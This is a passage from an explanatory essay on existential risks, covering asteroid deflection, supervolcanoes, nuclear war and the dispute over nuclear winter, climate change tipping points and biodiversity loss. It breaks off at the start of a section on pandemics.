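2024 YR4 never threatened humanity as a whole. A 1 km asteroid of the same density and speed would hit with about 4,600 times the energy. But the same methods apply to larger objects, which are easier to see.

If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, someone would have to move it. NASA tested one method on 26 September 2022, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the collision cut that by 33 minutes, or nearly 5%. A European spacecraft, Hera, has reached the pair to study the result and will spend six months there. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*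 (2026) reports that the Hera team presented its first findings on 25 November 2026. One aim of the mission is to measure the mass of Dimorphos, which researchers need to work out how much momentum the collision transferred and how other asteroids might respond.

DART doesn't prove that we could stop an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity. A 1 km asteroid with the density of Dimorphos would have about 300 times its mass, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by only about 1/300 as much. The available time matters as much as the size of the push, so early detection makes deflection much easier. Ignoring the details of the orbit, a change of one centimetre per second shifts an asteroid by about 3,200 km in ten years, half the radius of the Earth, but by only 320 km in one year. Baum thinks it unlikely that anyone would use deflection technology to steer an asteroid towards the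 Earth, because there are easier ways to do harm.

### Supervolcanoes

A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. The ash mostly falls within days, but sulphur gas reaches the stratosphere and forms tiny droplets that block sunlight for months or years. Temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests could fail in many countries at once.

If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years, modern humans have lived through about 12. Geologists have documented four in the last 100,000 years: Toba in Indonesia, Taupo in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala. A typical super-eruption is therefore very unlikely to kill everyone. Ord estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a super-eruption will cause an existential catastrophe this century. If the newer 17,000-year figure is right, his estimate implies that about one in 60 super-eruptions would do so.

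Toba, about 74,000 years ago, was roughly ten times the size of the smallest super-eruptions. Some researchers used to think it had nearly ended humanity. They saw signs that the human population had shrunk sharply at around that time, and one set of climate models gave a global cooling of 8 to 17°C. More recent evidence points to something milder:

- Newer models put the cooling at less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived.
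- Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no volcanic winter in East Africa.
- People at sites in South Africa did well both before and after the eruption, and there is evidence of survivors in India, much closer to Toba.
- Most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions.

None of this rules out a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery, because the climate records show only averages over decades. But even the largest eruption of the past two million years seems to have left people alive on two continents. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause human extinction.

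Flood basalts may have played a large part in three of the five biggest mass extinctions, but they are much rarer than super-eruptions and can last for hundreds of thousands of years. People would probably have time to adapt to one, or at least to see it coming.

The stronger reason to worry about volcanoes is the risk of eruptions that would not threaten extinction. In 2022 Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued that the world is badly underprepared for large eruptions. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* (2021) estimates that an eruption of size 7 on the eight-point volcanic explosivity index, one step below a super-eruption, happens at least every few hundred years. If the average interval were 500 years, the chance of one this century would be about 18%. Regulators in many fields require precautions against events this likely, even when the damage would be smaller.

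An eruption in the wrong place could do worldwide damage without being very large. Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland shut down air travel across northern Europe in 2010, although it ejected only about 1/2,000 as much material as the smallest super-eruption. Baum cites a study by Mani and colleagues that identifies seven places where an eruption could do outsized damage to the world economy, including the Strait of Malacca, which carries much of the world's shipping, and Taiwan, which makes many of its computer chips.

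On the newer estimate, a super-eruption this century is about 700 times as likely as an impact by an asteroid over 1 km. There is no volcanic equivalent of DART, so preparation would have to consist of better monitoring, food reserves and plans to feed people through several bad harvests. These measures would also help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, which makes them better value than the risk of volcanic extinction alone would suggest.

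### Stellar explosions

A supernova or gamma-ray burst close enough to Earth could strip away much of the ozone layer and expose living things to the Sun's ultraviolet light. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of one such event every 250 to 500 million years, which is at most 1 in 2.5 million per century. Baum thinks present-day civilisation could not survive one. Ord's estimate of 1 in a billion is 400 times lower, so he presumably thinks either that most would leave survivors or that no dangerous star nearby is about to explode. People could do little to stop a stellar explosion, and on any of these estimates it adds almost nothing to the total risk this century.

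## Nuclear war

The existential risk from nuclear war is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that it would destroy humanity's future. Ord puts this risk at 1 in 1,000 for the century. If a full-scale war has a 63% chance of happening in that time, his estimate implies that about one such war in 630 would destroy humanity's future. If the chance of war is only 5%, it implies one in 50. Researchers judge the likelihood of war mostly from history and politics, and rely on computer models of fires, climate and crops to estimate its effects.

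### Accidents and close calls

The Lancet Commission counted 22 accidents and 21 close calls from 1948 to 2010. An accident usually involves the weapons themselves. In 1961, for example, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground without exploding. In a close call, someone nearly uses the weapons on purpose. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

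An accidental explosion could destroy a city, but it would start a war only if a government mistook it for an attack, so close calls are a better guide to the risk of war. There were 21 in the period the Commission covered, or about one every three years. None led to war, but this sets only a loose upper limit of about 13% on the average chance that a close call would. The count also stops in 2010, and governments have good reasons to keep such incidents secret.

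Common Dreams reports that the Commission thinks a future nuclear conflict could start with a crisis between nuclear powers, an accidental detonation, terrorists with a nuclear device, or AI deploying the weapons. AI does not seem close to deploying nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, assume that AI now mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring. They add that all nuclear states keep their command systems very secret.

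### How likely a war is each year

In two quantitative models, the probability of full-scale nuclear war is about 1% a year, according to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food. At that rate, the chance of a war by 2100 is 52%. The superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 works out at 0.05% a year, 20 times lower, but they counted only catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. That difference in definition would explain the whole gap only if 19 out of 20 full-scale wars killed fewer than 800 million people, which is hard to believe if the famine models described below are even roughly right.

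The 77 years without a nuclear war are weak evidence about the annual risk. The chance of avoiding one for that long would be 46% if the risk were 1% a year and 96% if it were 0.05%, so the record favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about two.

The risk may also vary widely from year to year, which an average yearly figure doesn't show. Suppose a decade has nine quiet years with a 0.1% chance of war each and one year of crisis with a 9% chance. The average is about 1% a year, but the crisis accounts for nine tenths of the danger. Working telephone lines between governments during the crisis might then do more to prevent war than anything those governments did in the other nine years.

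The best-known measure of the danger is the Doomsday Clock, which a board of experts sets every year. It stands at 85 seconds to midnight, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*. The board also considers climate change and disruptive technologies, and the seconds cannot be converted into a probability of war.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the world had over 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s. Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine countries held about 12,000 in January 2026.

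| Category | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles, available for use | 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| On high alert | 2,100 to 2,200 |

The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia. Russia and the United States own about 83% of these usable warheads. China has about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year earlier, and now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. It seems to keep nearly all its warheads in storage, with perhaps 34 at most on deployed forces. Britain has raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 to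 260 and no longer publishes how many it has.

For the first time in over fifty years, no treaty limits the two largest arsenals. The last one, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer because he wanted a treaty that included China. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks quickly.

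Ten months later there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused to negotiate three-way cuts with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The Arms Control Association points out that a formal nuclear dialogue between these three countries, Britain and France has produced no tangible results on disarmament since it began in 2010. The association would prefer all five to freeze the size of their forces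 while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor treaty.

The end of New START probably affects the size of a possible war more than the chance of one. The United States and Russia both have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles. The treaty's regular declarations have also stopped, so each side knows less about the other's forces, and uncertain military planners tend to prepare for the worst. Nobody can say how much this adds to the yearly risk.

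### From targets to famine

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the science of nuclear winter at the request of the US Congress. It follows the process from the choice of targets to the effects on society. The committee did no modelling of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its task.

The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies to model: 2,000 warheads in a large exchange between major powers, 400 in a moderate one, 150 in a regional war, and a single detonation. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have. Some also assumed that countries would use every weapon, though they would more likely use about half. Targets matter too, because a city contains much more to burn than the empty land around a missile silo.

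The flash from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings, though it can also blow flames out and leave smouldering rubble. If there is enough fuel and the weather is right, the fires merge into a firestorm, which sends a powerful column of hot air upwards. With less fuel, the fire is more likely to advance downwind in a line.

The smoke contains black carbon, a dark soot that absorbs sunlight. How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain and snow remove most of it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can last for years, and sunlight warms it and lifts it even higher.

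Less sunlight would reach the ground immediately, and rainfall would change within two weeks. Land would cool quickly, while the oceans would cool slowly and might stay colder for decades after the soot had gone. Smoke and nitrogen oxides would also damage the ozone layer, letting more ultraviolet light through. Crops would fail because of cold, drought and lack of light. Hoarding and disrupted trade could turn a shortage into famine, even where some food remained.

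The amount of soot that matters is roughly

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per km² × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises high enough

If each of the last three factors is half as large as a study assumes, the soot will be an eighth of the study's estimate, so a forecast of 40 million tonnes would become 5 million.

*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the famine. The study examined six hypothetical wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. For each, it simulated the major crops and the catch of wild sea fish, and estimated the effects on livestock. Globeistan's *Nuclear war between two nations could spark global famine*, a news report on the study, puts the soot at 5 to 47 million tonnes for a war between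 India and Pakistan and 150 million for an all-out war between the United States and Russia. Surface temperatures would fall by 1 to 16°C, and the effects could last a decade or more.

Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after an India–Pakistan war and more than 5 billion after a US–Russia war. The first estimate assumes soot near the upper end of the range for an India–Pakistan war. Most victims would live far from the fighting. Xia and colleagues find that with more than 5 million tonnes of soot, almost every country would face mass food shortages, and neither livestock nor fish could make up for the lost crops. Wasting less food would help only a little.

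### The dispute over soot

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, reached a much milder conclusion. Their 2019 work, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, predicts that the fires would produce less soot and that the soot would spread less widely.

The two groups disagree mainly about the early steps. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that existing studies largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole world, but disagree about whether much soot would get there.

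The severity of a nuclear winter depends partly on how much of a modern city would burn. Researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than the fuel in forests, and the great city fires of the past may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. Collapsed concrete might also bury material that would burn in a standing building. Severity also depends on whether the fires merge into firestorms, which send smoke higher than scattered fires do. Water in the rising smoke can form rain that washes the soot out, but most models of rising smoke omit this, and many studies simply assumed a starting height for the soot. Predictions therefore range from a mild winter, in studies that assume less fuel, weaker fires and heavy rain, to a severe one, in studies that assume dense fuel, firestorms and dry smoke.

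The National Academies accept that intense fires can send smoke to the bottom of the stratosphere, so it is physically possible for soot to get that high. But observations don't show what share of the soot from a burning city would get there.

The disagreement also has a political side. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. If the first group is right, even a successful surprise attack could starve the country that launched it, an outcome some of them call "self-assured destruction". Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in rejecting this idea because they benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike possible. He also criticises them for not working with civilian scientists. Many of the civilian scientists also have political aims, such as reducing arsenals, but neither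 side's motives are evidence about how cities would burn. Ross accepts that some criticism of the civilian scientists' models is fair.

The National Academies' committee mostly avoided choosing between the two sides. It found relatively large uncertainty about the fires and their smoke, and about the final effects, which depend on how people behave. It recommended that different teams run their models on the same wars and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the presenters at the launch asked researchers to spend less time on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. A United Nations scientific panel is conducting the first UN study of the subject since 1988, with a report due in 2027.

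For now, it makes sense to give both views some weight. Even a 25% chance that 2 billion people would starve after an India–Pakistan war means 500 million expected deaths from famine, several times the death toll of the Second World War. One would have to be almost certain that the soot would stay low to disregard the risk of famine.

### Why most researchers expect survivors

If slightly more than 5 billion people died after a US–Russia war, about 3 billion would survive. Rodriguez thinks extinction would be very unlikely even if there were only 800 million survivors in a much colder climate. Only a war far worse than the worst case Xia and colleagues modelled could threaten everyone.

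The explosions themselves could reach only a small part of the world. If every usable warhead burned 100 square kilometres, the fires would cover less than 1% of the world's land. Fallout would spread much further, but its radiation weakens quickly. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate two weeks after an explosion is about a thousandth of the rate after one hour. Some long-lived contamination would remain and cause cancers for decades, but it would not stop people from having children.

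Some countries are also well placed to feed themselves. In most scenarios the targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and the oceans keep southern islands from cooling as much as the middle of a continent. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for combinations of hardy crops that could feed New Zealand through winters of different severity. It assumes that all foreign trade ends, even with Australia, and ignores food waiting for export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, which would give farmers some time to change crops.

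These are good reasons to expect survivors, though the studies behind them examine different harms separately. Xia and colleagues modelled how a changed climate would reduce the food supply. Survivors would also face fallout, disease and stronger ultraviolet light, all of which are more likely to kill people who are hungry.

### How a war could still be final

A nuclear war could add more to existential risk indirectly than by killing people. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's example, a damaged world cannot divert an asteroid. Researchers call a condition that raises several existential risks a risk factor. If a large war had a 10% chance of happening this century and would raise the chance of some other existential catastrophe by five percentage points, it would add 0.5 percentage points to total existential risk, five times Ord's whole estimate for nuclear war.

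A nuclear war could lead to a second war. If countries used about half of their weapons, as the National Academies' committee thinks likely, thousands of warheads would remain, and governments short of food would have more reasons to fight. A losing government might also use biological weapons. Even without more fighting, industry might never recover, or an emergency government that took power after the war might never give it up.

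The National Academies' report mentions that the cold might also trigger lasting ice age conditions, but gives no probability. Snow and ice reflect sunlight, so if they spread far enough during the dark years, they could keep the surface cold after the soot had gone. Humans survived the last ice age as hunter-gatherers, so even this would be more likely to prevent civilization from recovering than to kill everyone.

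### Food without much sunlight

Resilient foods are those that people could still produce after a sudden loss of sunlight from a war, an impact or an eruption. Examples include hardy crops moved closer to the equator, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* describes nuclear war as the most probable cause of such a loss. It studies a concentrate made from red maple leaves, first checking it for poisons because people do not normally eat tree leaves.

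*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from resilient foods for the worst war that Xia and colleagues studied, with 150 million tonnes of soot. People would need more than calories, since those living mainly on sugar would soon fall ill from lack of protein and vitamins.

Storing food in advance, the obvious alternative, is expensive. One person needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year for 2,100 calories a day. For 8.3 billion people, that is 1.8 billion tonnes, more than half the world's annual grain harvest. At $250 a tonne, one year's supply would cost about $450 billion, excluding storage, and the shortage could last several years. Buying so much grain quickly would also make food too expensive for many poor people today.

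Research, trial factories and emergency plans should cost far less than that. Most of the expense of resilient foods would come after the disaster, when governments would have to convert factories and move seeds and fuel quickly. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* lists this as a major uncertainty, because nobody knows how much industry, energy and trade would survive. Covid disrupted supplies even though it destroyed no factories. Governments could also make things worse with policies such as banning exports while their neighbours are starving.

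Bacterial protein could feed people in complete darkness, but producing it requires gas, electricity and steel tanks, which a war might destroy. Seaweed and hardy crops need less industry but some light. A country that prepared to produce both kinds of food would be less likely to be left without a workable plan after a war.

Resilient foods would mainly save people alive at the time, because billions of people would probably survive even without these foods. Their effect on existential risk is harder to estimate, and would come mostly from keeping societies stable enough to avoid a second war and to rebuild.

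## Climate change and environmental damage

Climate change will certainly harm later generations, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that both Ord and MacAskill think the direct risk of extinction is very low. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 this century, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, some of the damage is irreversible, and the people who will live with it have no vote on today's emissions. Barack Obama called climate change "the global threat of our time" in 2013, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called it an "existential threat". In polls cited by 80,000 Hours, young people routinely name it as the world's most pressing issue.

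### From emissions to warming

The world's temperature in 2100 will depend on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much stays in the air, and how strongly the climate responds. Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much warming countries' policies and pledges would lead to.

| UNEP report | Warming by 2100 under current policies | If countries keep their pledges for the next decade | If they also meet their net-zero targets |
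|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

The first two rows come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), which attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method. The last row comes from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The pledge figure rose in 2026 because the United States left the Paris Agreement and because UNEP raised its estimates of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

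The world has warmed by about 1.4°C, and every five years of emissions at the present rate add roughly 0.1°C. UNEP now considers it impossible to stay below 1.5°C, the lower of the two Paris limits. That limit is a political target, and survival does not depend on it. In PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit*, the climate scientist Andrew Weaver says it is not "some magical climate cliff".

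Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If S is the sensitivity and C is the concentration in parts per million (ppm), the eventual warming since pre-industrial times, when the concentration was about 280 ppm, is roughly

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

At 560 ppm, the warming equals the climate sensitivity, S. The best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, is 3°C, within the likely range of 2.5 to 4°C that Ord cited. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an 18% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. That seems high, because the IPCC's 90% range of 2 to 5°C leaves about 5% above 5°C, so most of the 18% would have to lie between 4.5 and 5°C.

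Warming could also exceed UNEP's headline projections. OKO.press' *ONZ* (2026) attaches a 66% probability to the 2.6°C figure, so there is about a one in three chance of exceeding it. Interia's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) gives a 10% risk of more than 3.4°C. Suppose current policies give a 66% chance of staying below 2.8°C and a 10% chance of passing 3.4°C. If the probabilities follow a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the hot side, the chance of passing 4°C by 2100 is about 2%, and the chance of passing 6°C is about 1 in 15,000.

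The second number depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve, so a different shape could change it greatly. Governments could abandon their current policies, or the climate could respond in ways the models leave out. Warming would also continue after 2100 if emissions did. Still, reaching 6°C this century would take a large surprise. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* goes further, claiming that most worst-case estimates for 2100 are now 3°C or less. That is too low for a worst case if there is a 10% chance of passing 3.4°C.

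### Heat and habitable land

People cool themselves by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Scientists measure combined heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade would probably die within hours, and many people die at lower readings.

Kemp and colleagues estimate that by around 2070, some 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Only about 30 million people do now, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast. The estimate assumes high emissions, rapid population growth and 2.8°C of warming by 2070, which current policies would not produce until about 2100. They also cite an IPCC finding that 50 to 75% of the world's population could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century.

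People exposed to dangerous heat can survive it with cool buildings, water and electricity, or by moving away. But many of the hottest regions are in poor countries with weak governments, where all of these options are hard to get.

Heat could kill everyone directly only if it made the whole world uninhabitable. 80,000 Hours says that the IPCC's worst cases involve about 6°C of warming, at which most of the Earth would still be habitable. Even if three quarters of the land outside Antarctica became uninhabitable, the rest would be more than three times the size of Europe. Warming of 6 to 9°C could also eventually melt enough of East Antarctica to raise sea levels by over 40 metres. This would flood most of the world's great ports, but slowly, and most land would remain above water. The greater danger is that hundreds of millions of people would need to move and other countries would refuse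 to let them in.

### Crop yields and economic growth

80,000 Hours argues that food production would hold up surprisingly well. At 5°C of warming, it expects wheat yields in temperate regions to rise by about 18%, because the growing season would be longer, and maize yields near the equator to fall by about 24%. It adds that yields have risen by around 200% since 1961, so even a 30% loss from climate change would probably leave them far higher than today.

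This claim looks reasonable for average yields, as long as agricultural research and trade continue. It depends on yields continuing to rise, because past increases wouldn't offset a 30% fall from today's level. To make up for that loss and feed 10 billion people instead of 8.3 billion, yields would have to grow by about 0.7% a year until 2100, before counting the damage from climate change. They have grown by about 1.7% a year since 1961.

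Harvests in some years would be much worse than average, however. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four leading maize regions, which include the American Midwest, far from the equator. The chance of production losses above 10% was 7% a year at 2°C of warming and 86% a year at 4°C. Grain stores can cover a loss that happens once in 14 years, but if it happened in six years out of seven, there would be hardly any good years in which to refill them. Prices would then rise worldwide, and some governments would ban exports. This could cause terrible famines, but a 10% loss of maize is tiny compared with the food losses in nuclear winters that researchers still expect billions of people to survive.

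80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about income. It takes a 30% loss of world GDP as the most negative estimate and assumes growth of 2.5% a year. In 75 years, people would be six times richer without climate change and 4.2 times richer with it. If the 2.5% is growth in total output, population growth would reduce the gain per person. With 10 billion people, the average person would be about 3.5 times richer even with climate change. The loss could also be greater if warming slows growth every year instead of lowering output once. If growth were 1.5% instead of 2.5%, the economy after 75 years would be three times as large as today's, but about half the size it would otherwise have been.

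*Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) reports lower damage, about 2 to 15% of GDP in 2100 for 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming. Even in the IPCC's most economically pessimistic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries. A 30% loss from a doubled income would leave people 40% richer than now.

These figures are good evidence that climate change alone is unlikely to make the world poorer than it is today. They are much weaker evidence against a collapse, because the scenarios assume economic growth. 80,000 Hours also points out that nothing in the IPCC's latest report suggests that civilisation will be destroyed. But Kemp and colleagues note that the IPCC found very few studies of catastrophic scenarios to assess, so the lack of such a warning is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

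### Tipping points, clouds and a runaway greenhouse

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if the temperature stops rising. The IPCC has identified 15 parts of the system that may have one. The West Antarctic ice sheet, for example, may start to melt irreversibly at around 2°C of warming, and it would not grow back to its present size even if temperatures returned to today's. Some changes would also release more greenhouse gas, as when Arctic permafrost thaws or drought and fire kill parts of the Amazon forest.

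Suppose each degree of warming releases enough gas to cause another f degrees, which in turn releases more. The total is then

total warming = W / (1 − f)

where W is the warming without this effect. If W is 3°C, the total is 3.3°C for f = 0.1 and 6°C for f = 0.5. At f = 1 the warming would continue until something else stopped it. The real f is not constant, and one tipping point can set off another, which is why Kemp and colleagues worry about a "tipping cascade". But permafrost and ice sheets also take decades to millennia to respond, so people would have time to adapt to much of the change, though not to reverse it.

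Temperatures could jump faster if stratocumulus clouds were lost. These low, flat clouds cover large areas of subtropical ocean and reflect sunlight. They last because their tops lose heat to space, which keeps the air beneath them mixing and brings up moisture from the sea. More carbon dioxide above the clouds slows this cooling. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, the clouds broke up at around 1,300 ppm of carbon dioxide and the world warmed by a further 8°C. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Schneider's team acknowledged substantial uncertainties.

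With a climate sensitivity of 3°C, a CO2 concentration of 1,300 ppm would already cause about 6.6°C of warming, so the total would be nearly 15°C. Much of the tropics would be deadly for part of the year, and survivors would probably have to live near the poles. However, the concentration is now about 430 ppm. At the recent rise of around 3 ppm a year, it would take nearly 300 years to reach 1,300 ppm. Only the highest emissions scenarios come close by 2100, and they look increasingly unlikely.

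A runaway greenhouse would kill everyone. Heat would evaporate water, the vapour would trap more heat, and this would continue until the oceans had boiled away, as may have happened on Venus. For this to start, the Earth would have to absorb more sunlight than an atmosphere full of steam can radiate back to space. Carbon dioxide traps heat but doesn't increase the sunlight reaching the Earth. The geological record is also reassuring. The IPCC's worst scenarios would bring back the temperatures of the Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, when the planet stayed hot for millions of years without a runaway greenhouse and mammals flourished. Kemp and colleagues mention that poorly understood cloud feedbacks might cause sudden, irreversible warming, but describe such effects as largely speculative.

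### The dispute over worst cases

Kemp and colleagues argue that nobody has properly studied whether climate change could end humanity, though they do not claim that it probably will. Warming of 3°C or more gets less coverage from the IPCC than its probability deserves. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% included a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict.

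They give several reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions and in the fall of some past societies. It could make wars and epidemics more likely, and leave humanity less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. It could also strain many countries at once, so that failed harvests, debt and unrest in one place spread to others, much as the 2007–2008 financial crisis did. Some of the countries facing extreme heat on their maps are already politically fragile, and the maps also mark the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

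An attempt to prevent warming could create a danger of this kind. Governments might spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within a few years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying, decades of hidden warming would arrive abruptly, when societies were already struggling to cope.

Burgess and colleagues agree that researchers should study catastrophes but deny that catastrophes are neglected. The two highest emissions scenarios make up about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts, although experts now widely consider them implausible. Kemp and colleagues' own maps rely partly on a scenario in which the world still depends heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. Burgess and colleagues also warn that exaggerated fears can do harm. Predictions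 of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisations and to China's one-child policy. In a recent international survey, 40% of young people said climate change made them hesitant to have children.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, concede that the highest emissions look unlikely. But a strong response from the climate, or more decades of moderate emissions, could produce the temperatures expected from the highest emissions. They also think Burgess and colleagues confuse high warming with catastrophe, since a fragile society might collapse after moderate warming. They seem right on this point, because researchers can overuse very high emissions scenarios and still neglect catastrophic outcomes. For example, they can use such a scenario to predict wheat yields without studying whether hungry countries would go to war.

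Their numerical illustration is less convincing. They list five layers of risk: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The 99% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that one failure is enough, which it might not be. Very high emissions might do limited damage if the climate responded weakly, and a fragile society needs some shock to bring it down. If all five layers had to fail, and their failures were independent, the chance would be 1 in 10 billion. The true chance must lie between the two results because the layers affect each other, but we can't tell where from either calculation.

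Climate change may also increase other existential risks, and these indirect effects could easily be larger than the direct risk. If it raised all the other risks in Ord's table by a fiftieth, his total of 1 in 6 would increase by about 0.3 percentage points, three times his estimate for climate change itself. Most of that total comes from AI and engineered pathogens, though, and heat and hunger would not obviously make either much more dangerous. The link to nuclear war is easier to see, but even doubling Ord's nuclear risk would add only 1 in 1,000. On his numbers, climate change would rank near AI only if it seriously weakened the governments and institutions that have to control new technology. Nobody has measured that effect, which is a better reason for the research Kemp calls for than for a high estimate.

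Critics can point to a long record of successful adaptation. According to the Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group, deaths per person from extreme weather have fallen by a factor of 25 or more over the past century, despite warming. Richer countries have better warnings, stronger buildings and larger food reserves. This record is a good reason to expect people to cope with gradual change, but it provides little evidence about how they would fare if trade and government broke down.

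### Biodiversity loss and pollution

Farming, logging, hunting and pollution are wiping out other species, and climate change makes this worse. People depend on living things to pollinate crops, keep soil fertile and clean water, so the losses could cause great harm. In a 2021 review of this dependence, the economist Partha Dasgupta did not outline a direct path to human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a 2018 literature survey by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who found growing scepticism that biodiversity loss is an existential risk. They thought civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as a 90% loss of biodiversity happened.

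Part of the reason is that most of our calories come from a few crops that farmers plant themselves, and the main cereals are pollinated by the wind or pollinate themselves. A world without wild bees would have less fruit and fewer kinds of vegetables, but it would still have wheat and rice. The argument is weaker for soil microbes and ocean life, which scientists understand less well. Ord thinks environmental damage could create threats that nobody has recognised yet.

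Chemical pollution could in principle end humanity by making people infertile. Some studies link endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones and are found in many plastics and pesticides, to falling fertility. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it premature to call them an extinction threat but wants more research. To cause extinction, they would have to make almost everyone sterile, including people in remote places with little exposure, and fertility treatment would have to fail. The damage would also probably build up over decades, and people would quickly notice if large numbers of couples who wanted children could not have them. A chemical whose effects appeared only in the next generation would be more dangerous, because it could spread around the world before anyone knew what it did.

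## Natural and engineered pandemics

Disease has caused the largest death tolls in human history, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). Smallpox alone killed roughly 500 million people in the twentieth century. But no epidemic has come close to ending humanity. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is over 300 times as likely as a natural one to cause an existential catastrophe this century. Disagreement about the risk from engineered pandemics is mostly about whether people could design a disease without the limits of natural ones, and whether anyone would release it.

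### The worst epidemics so far

| Epidemic | Deaths | Share of the population |
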